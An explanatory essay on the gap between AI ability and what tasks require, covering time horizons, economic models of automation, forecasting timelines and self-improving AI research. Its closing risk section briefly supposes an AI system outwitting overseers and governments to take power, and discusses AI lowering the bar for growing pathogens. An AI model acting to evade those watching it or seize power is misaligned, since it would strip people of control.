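| Task | How to check a result | Cost of one check | AI compared with skilled people |
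|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Run the proof through Lean | Computer time | Ahead on many open problems |
| Speeding up training code | Run the code and time it | Computer time | Far ahead of a day's human work |
| Changing opinions by text | Ask someone before and after | About £3 for a participant's time | Ahead |
| Forecasting events | Wait for the outcome | Weeks or years of waiting | About level |
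| Open-ended AI research | Have experts study the paper | Days of experts' time | Behind |

Quick, easy checking helps AI in two ways. During training, a developer can have a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce the attempts that pass the check. After training, the model can make many attempts at a new problem and discard the failures. Neither method works well if each check takes an expert several days.

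The details fit this explanation too. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is apparently valid but very hard to follow. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether anyone can follow it. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study also complained of dense, unclear writing. In both cases, the AI did well at work a computer can check and badly at work that needs a reader to judge.

AI's success at persuasion is harder to attribute to easy checking, because each check requires a paid participant and one participant's change of mind is a very noisy measure. Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary commercial models with written instructions, and the models were more persuasive than people mainly because they could produce so many facts so quickly. An AI system can evidently outperform people without easy checking if it has a large enough advantage of another kind.

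Easier checking might not have saved the rejected papers either. Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and found many of the faults that human experts later raised. The agents lacked a better idea to try next and mostly responded by adding caveats.

Tasks that are easy to check also tend to be short and to have a goal that someone else has set, and either trait could explain AI's success on them. It is also easiest to show that AI is ahead of humans on these tasks. If a model gave better advice than a professor about which research to pursue, people might not notice for ten years.

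Even so, the difficulty of checking explains the gap between faster code and rejected papers much better than closeness to a ceiling does. Easy checking affects how soon AI pulls ahead, but it can't create the headroom that limits how far ahead AI can get. A computer can check a game of noughts and crosses instantly, for example, but the game has no headroom. Slow checking or limited headroom could explain why AI is level with human forecasters, since developers have to wait for new outcomes and some forecasting error is irreducible.

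One way to separate the two explanations is to follow AI over time on a task that leaves plenty of room for improvement and has no quick way to check answers. Anthropic has tried something similar with decisions about what to do next in a research project. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made an unhelpful choice, and asked various Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If Claude can be trusted to judge Claude, that suggests some progress on a task where answers can't simply be tested. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

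## How much ability practical tasks require

Most paid work requires less ability than proving an open conjecture or debating a world champion. A payroll clerk, for example, has to pay everyone the right amount, and a travel agent has to book flights that connect. An employer who wants an AI system to do such work only needs one that does it well enough.

Suppose we rank every task in the economy from easiest to hardest, and let F(c) be the share that a system of ability c can do well enough. How much ability the economy requires depends on the shape of F, most of all for the hardest tasks.

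### Whether the hardest tasks come to an end

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) build an economic model around a curve of this kind. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do every task people can. They split jobs into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or noticing that a student looks confused, and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each.

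That ranking is very different from a ranking by human talent. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while a brain may use the equivalent of billions. Walking over rough ground feels effortless to people but takes a machine a lot of computation. The last tasks machines learn could therefore be ones that nearly everyone can do.

Korinek and Suh compare two shapes for the curve. In one, difficulty has an upper bound B, and in the other it has a long tail:

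```
upper bound:  F(c) = log c / log B   (up to c = B, then 1)
long tail:    F(c) = 1 − c^(−λ)
```

Here c is the computation needed for the hardest task machines can do, and λ sets how thin the tail is. With an upper bound, each tenfold increase in c adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks machines can do, until they can do all of them. With a long tail, each tenfold increase removes the same *fraction* of the remaining tasks, so some always remain. The table shows an imaginary economy in which machines can already do 60% of tasks.

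| Increase in c | Tasks left, upper bound | Tasks left, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| 10-fold | 30% | 20% |
| 100-fold | 20% | 10% |
| 1,000-fold | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000-fold | 0% | 2.5% |
| 100,000-fold | 0% | 1.25% |

In this example, automation is faster at first in the economy that never becomes fully automated. We therefore can't infer from rapid early progress whether machines will eventually do everything.

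The main argument for an upper limit on how hard human tasks can be is that the brain can do only a finite amount of computing. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) treats the question as unsettled, since the brain's capabilities might be effectively unbounded. Some tasks may also stay with people for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and more intelligent AI would not reduce their number. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work people may want to keep in human hands even when a machine could do it.

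In the model, wages can collapse well before machines reach the hardest tasks. While machines can do few tasks, workers are scarce and earn more than the machines do. As machines take over more tasks, the workers crowd into those that remain, until some of them have to compete directly with machines. If a unit of machinery does as much as a unit of labour, and the economy has K units of machinery and L of labour, this happens when

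`F(c) = K / (K + L)`

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour, which puts the threshold at 4.6 / 5.6, or about 82% of tasks. Investment in more machinery would raise that threshold. In their fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years, and machines can do every task after five. In another, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks unautomated. Wages collapse there too, but start rising around the ninth year, once investment has made workers scarce again. When machines instead take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, much as they have in the past.

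These dates come from assumptions about how fast c grows, so they are not forecasts. The model also leaves out ability beyond the human level. Its hardest task is the hardest thing people do, so greater ability adds nothing once machines can do that. Korinek and Suh assume that new kinds of work only recombine the same small tasks. If that is right, a machine that could do all of them could do every step needed to cure Alzheimer's disease, but it might take far too long to find the right combination.

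### When exceptional ability is worth paying for

A hospital doesn't send every patient with a sore throat to its best diagnostician. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, work out which cases she should see. In their model, every question lies at some distance d from a question with a known answer. A routine worker extrapolates from the known answer, and the extrapolation becomes less reliable as d grows. A genius works out a new answer, which is always right but costs more effort the further the question is from what people already know. The value of each one's work is

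```
routine worker:  1 − d/q    (zero when d is more than q)
genius:          1 − η × d²
```

The limit q is the distance at which a routine worker's guess becomes worthless, and η sets how quickly the genius's effort rises. The table uses illustrative values of 0.4 for q and 2 for η.

| Distance from a known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Gain from using the genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
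| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The genius adds nothing on a textbook case. She adds the most at a distance of 0.4, where the routine worker has just become useless, and less on the strangest cases because they take so much effort. With a higher η, her time can be best spent on somewhat easier questions, where a routine worker would still be some help.

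Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that need more effort than human ones. At first, managers leave the routine workers where they are, so human geniuses move to the most unusual questions and AI takes the ones in between. Later, managers can reassign everyone, and AI replaces routine workers completely if its η is no more than 1/q². In the example, that limit is 6.25, so an AI could be three times as inefficient as the human genius and still do at least as well as routine workers on every question. Near a known answer, d² is tiny, so even an inefficient genius needs little effort.

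This result depends on ignoring wages and the price of running the AI. When a task is very close to a known answer, using a genius helps so little that any appreciable difference in price would outweigh the gain.

The overall value of genius would depend on how many questions routine workers can't answer. In his essay for Second Thoughts, Newman could not say whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. He expects something like the lower figure if progress comes from a steady run of small successes that each take a lot of ordinary work. The higher figure would require people to routinely miss breakthroughs that someone could have found in the data they already had. Firms may also be slow to find questions suited to genius-level AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), discussing Agrawal and Gans's work on his blog, writes that the supply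 of such AI may at first exceed demand.

### A hundred steps in a row

A task made entirely of easy steps can still be hard to finish. If all *n* steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of finishing is *p*^*n*. To finish a 100-step task half the time, a worker must get each step right 99.3% of the time. Finishing it 99% of the time requires 99.99% reliability on each step.

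| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps the worker can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Improving a worker's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets the worker finish jobs ten times as long, even though it adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this argument about language models and warns that short tests can therefore make further investment in AI look less worthwhile than it is. So even on a fixed-bar task made of simple steps, ability far beyond what any one step seems to need can help.

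The formula also assumes that nobody catches mistakes. Suppose a worker gets each step right 99% of the time, catches nine out of ten mistakes, and redoes those steps. The worker will finish about 90% of 100-step jobs instead of 37%, the same as someone who makes a tenth as many mistakes but never checks for them. Experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models can sometimes correct their own errors, but that their accuracy does not stay constant over a long job.

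### The time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. To estimate it, METR gives the model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts the model would succeed half the time. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

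The length of task an AI model can handle can fall sharply when it has to succeed more often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR gave that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it should complete about half of the tasks that take people that long. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The model could therefore seem ready for half a day's work or for half an hour's, depending on how often its user can accept failure. The longer figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from under two hours to over 20. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and newer models have longer horizons.

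For many jobs, even 80% is far too low. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate halves with every additional 50% horizon, as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. The horizon at success rate *s* is then

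`horizon at s = 50% horizon × ln(s) / ln(0.5)`

Under this rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rule would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times what METR found.

The shape of the curve matters even more at high success rates. With Ord's rule, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR fits a different curve, and the one that passes through both of its figures gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Both estimates are extrapolations. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) says its data are too limited to measure horizons confidently even at 95%. Hamilton (2026) suggests that the best systems also make random errors on the shortest tasks. A model that fails at 2% of even trivial tasks has no 99% horizon,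 because no task is short enough for it to succeed 99% of the time.

People don't meet these standards either. Ord estimates from METR's graph that people succeed at about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half. Their success rate fell more slowly on longer tasks and was still above 20% at 12 hours. A constant rate of failure would have reduced it to about 6%. One explanation is that people are better at recovering from mistakes. Another is that the graph combines people of different ability, and the better ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

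### What 80% success means for one task

After Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data, Ord withdrew his hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from the curve whether failures become rarer later in a task. Suppose some tasks are easy for an agent and others hard, and the chance of failure per minute stays constant within each task. The agent fails at nearly all the long, hard tasks, so almost all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones, where it seldom fails. The combined curve then flattens out, just as it would if failures became rarer later in a task.

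Repeated attempts provide better evidence. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on 100 tasks of the same length might have an 80% chance on every task, or it might always succeed on 80 of them and always fail on the other 20. It would succeed twice in a row on 64% of the tasks in the first case and on 80% in the second. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the attempts had been independent. The real pattern therefore seems closer to the second case, though a shared technical fault would also tend to make attempts end the same way.

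This makes a moderate success rate more useful to an employer than it sounds. If a firm can find out which 80 kinds of task its AI system always gets right, it can safely give those tasks to the system.

METR's tasks are also easier to delegate than much real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score all of them, that few of them punish a mistake severely, and that none involve other agents. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that real research is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses OpenAI and Google data from November 2026 to argue that the tasks AI can complete inside those companies are much shorter than projections from METR's chart imply. METR has since added tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked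 models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful.

### Cheap models and expensive ones

The AI models people buy are some evidence of how much ability their tasks require. If most work needed the most capable AI available, customers would have little use for last year's models, however cheap.

In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card were matching the leading models of a year earlier. A task whose requirements stay fixed therefore soon costs almost nothing to automate, provided the benchmark reflects what the task needs.

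Some customers use cheaper models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model the user chooses, reported in December 2025 that about a third of the text it handled went to open models, which anyone can download and run. More than half of that was role-play and storytelling, where an occasional mistake does little harm. But OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in a 2025 survey that open models handled only 13% of companies' AI work. Price also had little effect on usage at OpenRouter, where models that cost 10% less were used less than 1% more.

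A calculation suggests why people who could save money so often don't. Suppose a cheap model writes a report for 5 cents and gets it right 90% of the time, while a strong one charges $1 and gets it right 97% of the time. The strong model costs 95 cents more and prevents 7 failures in every 100 reports, so it is worth the extra money if

`cost of a faulty report > $0.95 / 0.07 = about $14`

Losing an hour of a lawyer's time costs much more than $14, but a dull line in a story costs nothing. If both prices fell to a tenth, the strong model would be worth buying whenever a faulty report cost more than $1.40, rather than $14. Lower prices therefore make the cheap model affordable for more tasks and the strong model worth choosing over it more often. Sales of the strongest models show that their extra reliability is worth a small extra payment, not that weaker models can't do the work.

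METR compared AI and human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR looked for the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which AI and human work buy the same improvement. Below that budget AI is the better buy, and above it people are. METR estimated, very roughly, that a 1% speedup takes people about 16 hours and costs about $2,500.

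Six AI models then started from a version that people had already improved 78 times, with up to $10,000 each to spend. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their expenditure horizons were close to zero. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the longest expenditure horizon was $3,300. On this task, the older models were no use at any budget, while models from about a year later could compete with skilled people on small budgets. Newman expected such abrupt jumps from one generation of models to the next.

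### Returns to ability among people

Researchers have also studied whether extra ability stops mattering in human careers once someone has enough. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed American children since the 1970s who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test at about age 13. In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010), Robertson, Smeets and colleagues divided the top 1% into quarters by their mathematics scores. Those in the highest quarter later earned more doctorates, published more scientific papers and registered more patents than those in the lowest. Even in this extremely able group, there was no sign that extra ability stopped making a difference above some level.

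*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a test they had taken for military service. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower on average than the men just below them in pay.

The two findings are compatible because the Swedish study measures the average ability of people at each wage, not the effect of ability on wages. Suppose 1,000 able people earn €60,000 each and 1,000 ordinary people earn €40,000 each. Ten people in each group then get lucky and earn another €1 million a year. Only half of these top earners are able, while everyone earning €60,000 is. Average ability therefore falls at the very top, even though able people earn €20,000 more than ordinary people with the same luck.

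The Swedish result is good evidence that very high pay depends heavily on things other than ability, but much weaker evidence that a more able worker would get no more done. The American study measures achievements more directly, but the highest-scoring children may also have had better teachers and more encouragement. Neither study includes anyone close to a superintelligence, and neither does the older study of gifted children that Kording and Marinescu cite.

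Some of the achievements also required beating other applicants. If every candidate for a professorship became equally more able, there would still be one professorship, though the candidates might make more discoveries in total.

### Tasks whose requirement moves

That professorship is a rival task, so it has no permanent place in a list of tasks ordered by difficulty. If two chess players both improve by 400 Elo points, each can expect the same score against the other as before.

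The reliability a task requires changes in the same way. Suppose a company has 100 computers, an intruder needs to get into only one, and each computer has a 99.9% chance of resisting attack. As with a job of 100 steps, the chance that they all resist is 90%. If better attackers reduce each computer's chance to 99%, the chance that they all resist falls to 37%, even though the defenders are as good as before. To get back to 90%, the defenders have to cut each computer's chance of being breached tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%.

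METR's tasks don't include opponents. In a passage Witkin quotes, METR says that coordinating or competing with other agents would probably make its tasks harder. A time horizon measured on these tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a system would do in a negotiation or a lawsuit.

Korinek and Suh's curve can still describe when machines take over such work. A bank can replace its traders with a program as soon as the program trades better than they do, so replacing people takes a finite amount of ability even when the task is competitive. But the bank then has to keep up with other banks' programs. It needs more and more ability until extra skill no longer helps, as in checkers, or until the next improvement costs more than it would earn.

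## What the gap implies for capability forecasts and timelines

AI can take over a task once it can do it well, even if it never improves further. The date it reaches that point depends on how far it is below the task's requirement today and how fast it is improving. The maximum ability AI could reach has little effect on the date unless that maximum is below the requirement, in which case AI never becomes good enough.

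Time horizons, which rate a model by the length of task it can complete, make the wait easy to calculate. If the horizon doubles every *d* months,

`months to wait = d × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)`

If a model has a horizon of 8 hours, or one working day, and a firm needs a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, the model's horizon must become 20 times as long. That is about 4.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling the firm would wait about 17 months. If it needed 320 hours, it would wait only four months longer, because that is one more doubling. If progress were half as fast, the wait for 160 hours would be about 17 months longer.

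### A ceiling above the requirement

Progress may slow gradually as it nears a maximum. In the table, the horizon starts at 8 hours, doubles about every four months while it is far below its maximum, and then levels off along an S-curve.

| Maximum horizon | Horizon after 8 months | Horizon after 16 months | Wait for 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 hours | 128 hours | 17 months |
| 1,600 hours | 32 hours | 119 hours | 18 months |
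| 320 hours | 30 hours | 93 hours | 21 months |
| 100 hours | 26 hours | 58 hours | Never |

Even a maximum of only twice the requirement delays the firm by just four months.

The table also shows why nobody can estimate the maximum of an S-curve from its early part. After eight months, the horizon is 32 hours with no maximum and 30 hours with a maximum of 320 hours, and no existing test is precise enough to distinguish them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve, since tiny changes in the early data would produce very different maximums. METR also sees no sign of a slowdown so far, but one would expect none at this stage whether the maximum is a few doublings away or very far off.

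### How fast time horizons are growing

Recent estimates of the doubling time are much shorter than the first. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put it at about seven months since 2019, and perhaps less since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days for models released since 2024, though METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. The firm would wait 30 months if the doubling time were seven months, and 13 months if it were 89 days.

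*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the 2026 estimates, describes growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It links this pace to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it cost little. The essay forecasts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computation.

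No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would reach the firm's 160 hours in two doublings, or about seven months.

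But nobody knows the starting point that precisely. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At four months per doubling, the two ends of that range are almost 15 months of progress apart.

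Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours, roughly the figure in the November report.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress. But if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were also more skilled, the doubling time could be wrong too, and METR had not published the data needed to check.

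Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that AI models have almost as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones, but that beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the recent pace more impressive. By Lee's figures, the best time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40 between March 2023 and December 2024, mostly in the easier range. It then rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours in only 14 months.

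### Waiting for real work

The firm in the example could also easily set its requirement too low. METR times people who are as new to the project as a recent hire would be. Naam reports estimates that someone who knows the work well could be up to ten times as fast. So a month of that person's work might correspond to a 1,600-hour METR task, which would add 13 months to the firm's wait.

Naam calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The 80% horizons projected from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if AI improved as fast on real work as on METR's tasks, its performance on real work would lag by about 20 months. Naam thinks the lag is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

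Progress at OpenAI looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figures were 13% and 35%. The agents thus succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At a success rate of about a quarter, the length of task they could complete more than doubled in seven months, a pace within METR's range.

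Results also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude takes 13 months to cover if horizons double every four months, and longer where progress is slower, as it may well be where judgement matters. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

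### When AI does the research

The maximum matters more once AI can improve AI. Better systems would do research faster, which would produce still better systems sooner. Forethought describes three such feedback loops, in software, chip design and chip production. In the simplest models of these loops, progress becomes infinitely fast, which Forethought considers implausible because every loop must eventually run out of possible improvements.

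Davidson and Houlden, whose estimate of the room left in software Forethought used, modelled the software loop. Their key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can do twice as much research. But if *r* is 1, the next doubling also takes twice as much research as the last, so it takes the same time. In general,

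`time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)`

If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than two years. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

So *r* cannot stay above 1 for ever. Near the limit, even an enormous research effort yields hardly any improvement, and *r* approaches zero. The table shows what happens if the first doubling again takes six months and *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. Progress speeds up until *r* drops to 1, then slows down.

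| Room left in software | Starting *r* | Doublings before progress slows | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 1.2 | 2 | 5.4 months |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 2 | 5 | 2.1 months |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 1.2 | 7 | 4.0 months |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 2 | 20 | 2.6 days |

If the limit is 12 orders of magnitude away, as Forethought estimates, progress would become extraordinarily fast with a starting *r* of 2 but would accelerate only modestly with a starting *r* of 1.2. A long acceleration therefore requires a high *r* as well as a distant limit.

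The 2.6-day figure is not a believable forecast. Training a leading model takes much longer, and researchers also need chips to run experiments. Nobody has measured *r* for research that AI does alone, because no company works that way yet.

The best public evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speedup came from using AI in the research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3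 times this year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the measure covers tasks with easily checked answers and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup since. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speedup.

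Progress has also accelerated before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering.

Even if METR is right, a doubled pace does not mean that *r* is above 1. People at Anthropic still direct the research, and some of the speedup may come from handing more of the work to AI. That part of the speedup will end once there is no more work to hand over. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this. If time horizons also began doubling twice as fast, every two months, the firm would wait less than nine months instead of 17.

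### Scores that look like ceilings

On the benchmark curve that Ho and colleagues fitted, scores level off near 100% even if the model keeps improving as fast as before. A plateau near 100% therefore doesn't show that progress has stopped, although forecasters who expect it to stop often point to scores that are no longer rising.

Harder tests can show whether a model is still improving, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that a question set called GPQA cost about $100,000 to make, which shocked many academics in 2024, and that tests for newer models keep getting more expensive. When companies don't have enough good tests, they rely on opinion. In an example from the same essay, researchers were asked whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and they said no.

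Faulty questions can limit benchmark scores regardless of a model's ability. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems but failed those tests would score about 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. A model could therefore score higher than 84% by reproducing memorized answers, without being better at programming.

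In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a test written by mathematicians, after finding errors in 42% of its problems. Some of the apparent room for improvement on the old version may therefore not have been real.

Everyday users may also see no improvement, because a better model has little room to do better at small talk or a request for a banana bread recipe. People with harder work have more reason to notice. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power. They don't pay for the AI themselves, but they evidently have plenty of tasks for which the agents are useful.

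### Why published timelines differ

Forecasters often disagree about when "AGI" will arrive while meaning different things by it. The AI Futures Project avoids the term for its first milestone, the *automated coder*, an AI system that can take over all the coding at a company developing AI. A system that did the work at an absurd price would not count. The next milestones are an AI system that can fully automate AI research and, later, one that can do any task on a computer as well as the best experts.

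The project expects these soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi disagrees with its forecast for automated AI research. He puts the chance of such research arriving in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", and would still be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Since AI research includes coding, an automated coder should arrive no later than automated research.

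In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a more demanding milestone. It defined AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The experts' median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, so their forecasts imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

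More than 20 years separate 2027 from 2050. We can use the doubling formula to estimate how much of that gap comes from the definitions. Suppose the institute's definition requires a horizon a thousand times as long as the one automated AI research requires. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take a little over three years at four months each and about six years at seven months each. If both groups expected horizons to keep growing at those rates in every field, their different definitions would explain only three to six years of the gap.

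The rest must come mainly from how fast each group expects AI to improve, including whether it expects the trend to last. But the two causes are hard to separate completely, because the institute's definition covers every such occupation, so the date depends on the one in which AI progresses most slowly. AI could surpass professionals in 99 of 100 occupations by 2032 and still not count as AGI for decades.

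If AI's horizon in that occupation were now 10 minutes and the job required 160 hours, the horizon would have to grow 960-fold, or double about ten times. If it doubled every four months, AI would be good enough by early 2030. For the date to be 2050, each doubling would have to take more than two years. Someone who expects such slow progress in a job built on personal trust or years of experience could accept METR's software trend and still agree with the institute's panel.

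The forecasts were also made at different times. The institute ran its survey about six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which thezvi says led many people to shorten their timelines. Asking the panel the same question again would show how much of the gap came from news the panel had not yet seen.

Disagreement about maximum ability should have little direct effect on the institute's date. The best professionals already exceed the 90th percentile, so AI could reach that level without exceeding the best people at anything. Someone who thinks AI will level off at the human maximum could therefore expect AGI in 2030, while someone who thinks the maximum is far higher could expect it in 2050.

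## What the gap implies for risk

AI could do some kinds of harm with no more ability than skilled people already have. Trained biologists can grow known pathogens, and criminals break into badly protected networks every day. An AI system that gave those skills to anyone who asked would be dangerous even if it never surpassed the best people. Other harms would require an AI system to stay ahead of capable opponents. To take power from a government, it would have to outwit people who can watch it, change their plans and use AI of their own.

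### Fixed tasks and lasting leads

Growing a known pathogen is a fixed-bar task, since it gets no harder when other people become better biologists. Once one AI model can guide a novice through the work, any later model of equal ability can too. Epoch AI found that small models catch up with the leading ones in about a year. This suggests that a developer's safeguards can keep such help from the general public for about that long, after which people may get it from a model they can download and run themselves.

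Most novices would still fail, but small chances add up across many attempts. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a weapon, and each has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% a year. If AI raises each person's chance to one in a hundred, that rises to about 63%. AI might also encourage more people to try.

Whether a break-in is a fixed-bar task depends on the victim. A clinic that has not updated its software for years presents the same obstacle every day, so an attacker only has to be good enough to get past it once. A large bank changes its defences when it sees a new kind of attack, so an attacker has to stay ahead of the bank's staff, though perhaps only for an afternoon. To take over a country, an attacker would have to stay ahead for months or years against opponents who could study each move.

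The limit on how intelligent AI could become matters a great deal for whether it could outmanoeuvre a government, but has little effect on whether it could make a pathogen or treat patients, as long as it can at least match a trained specialist.

### The levels at which developers act

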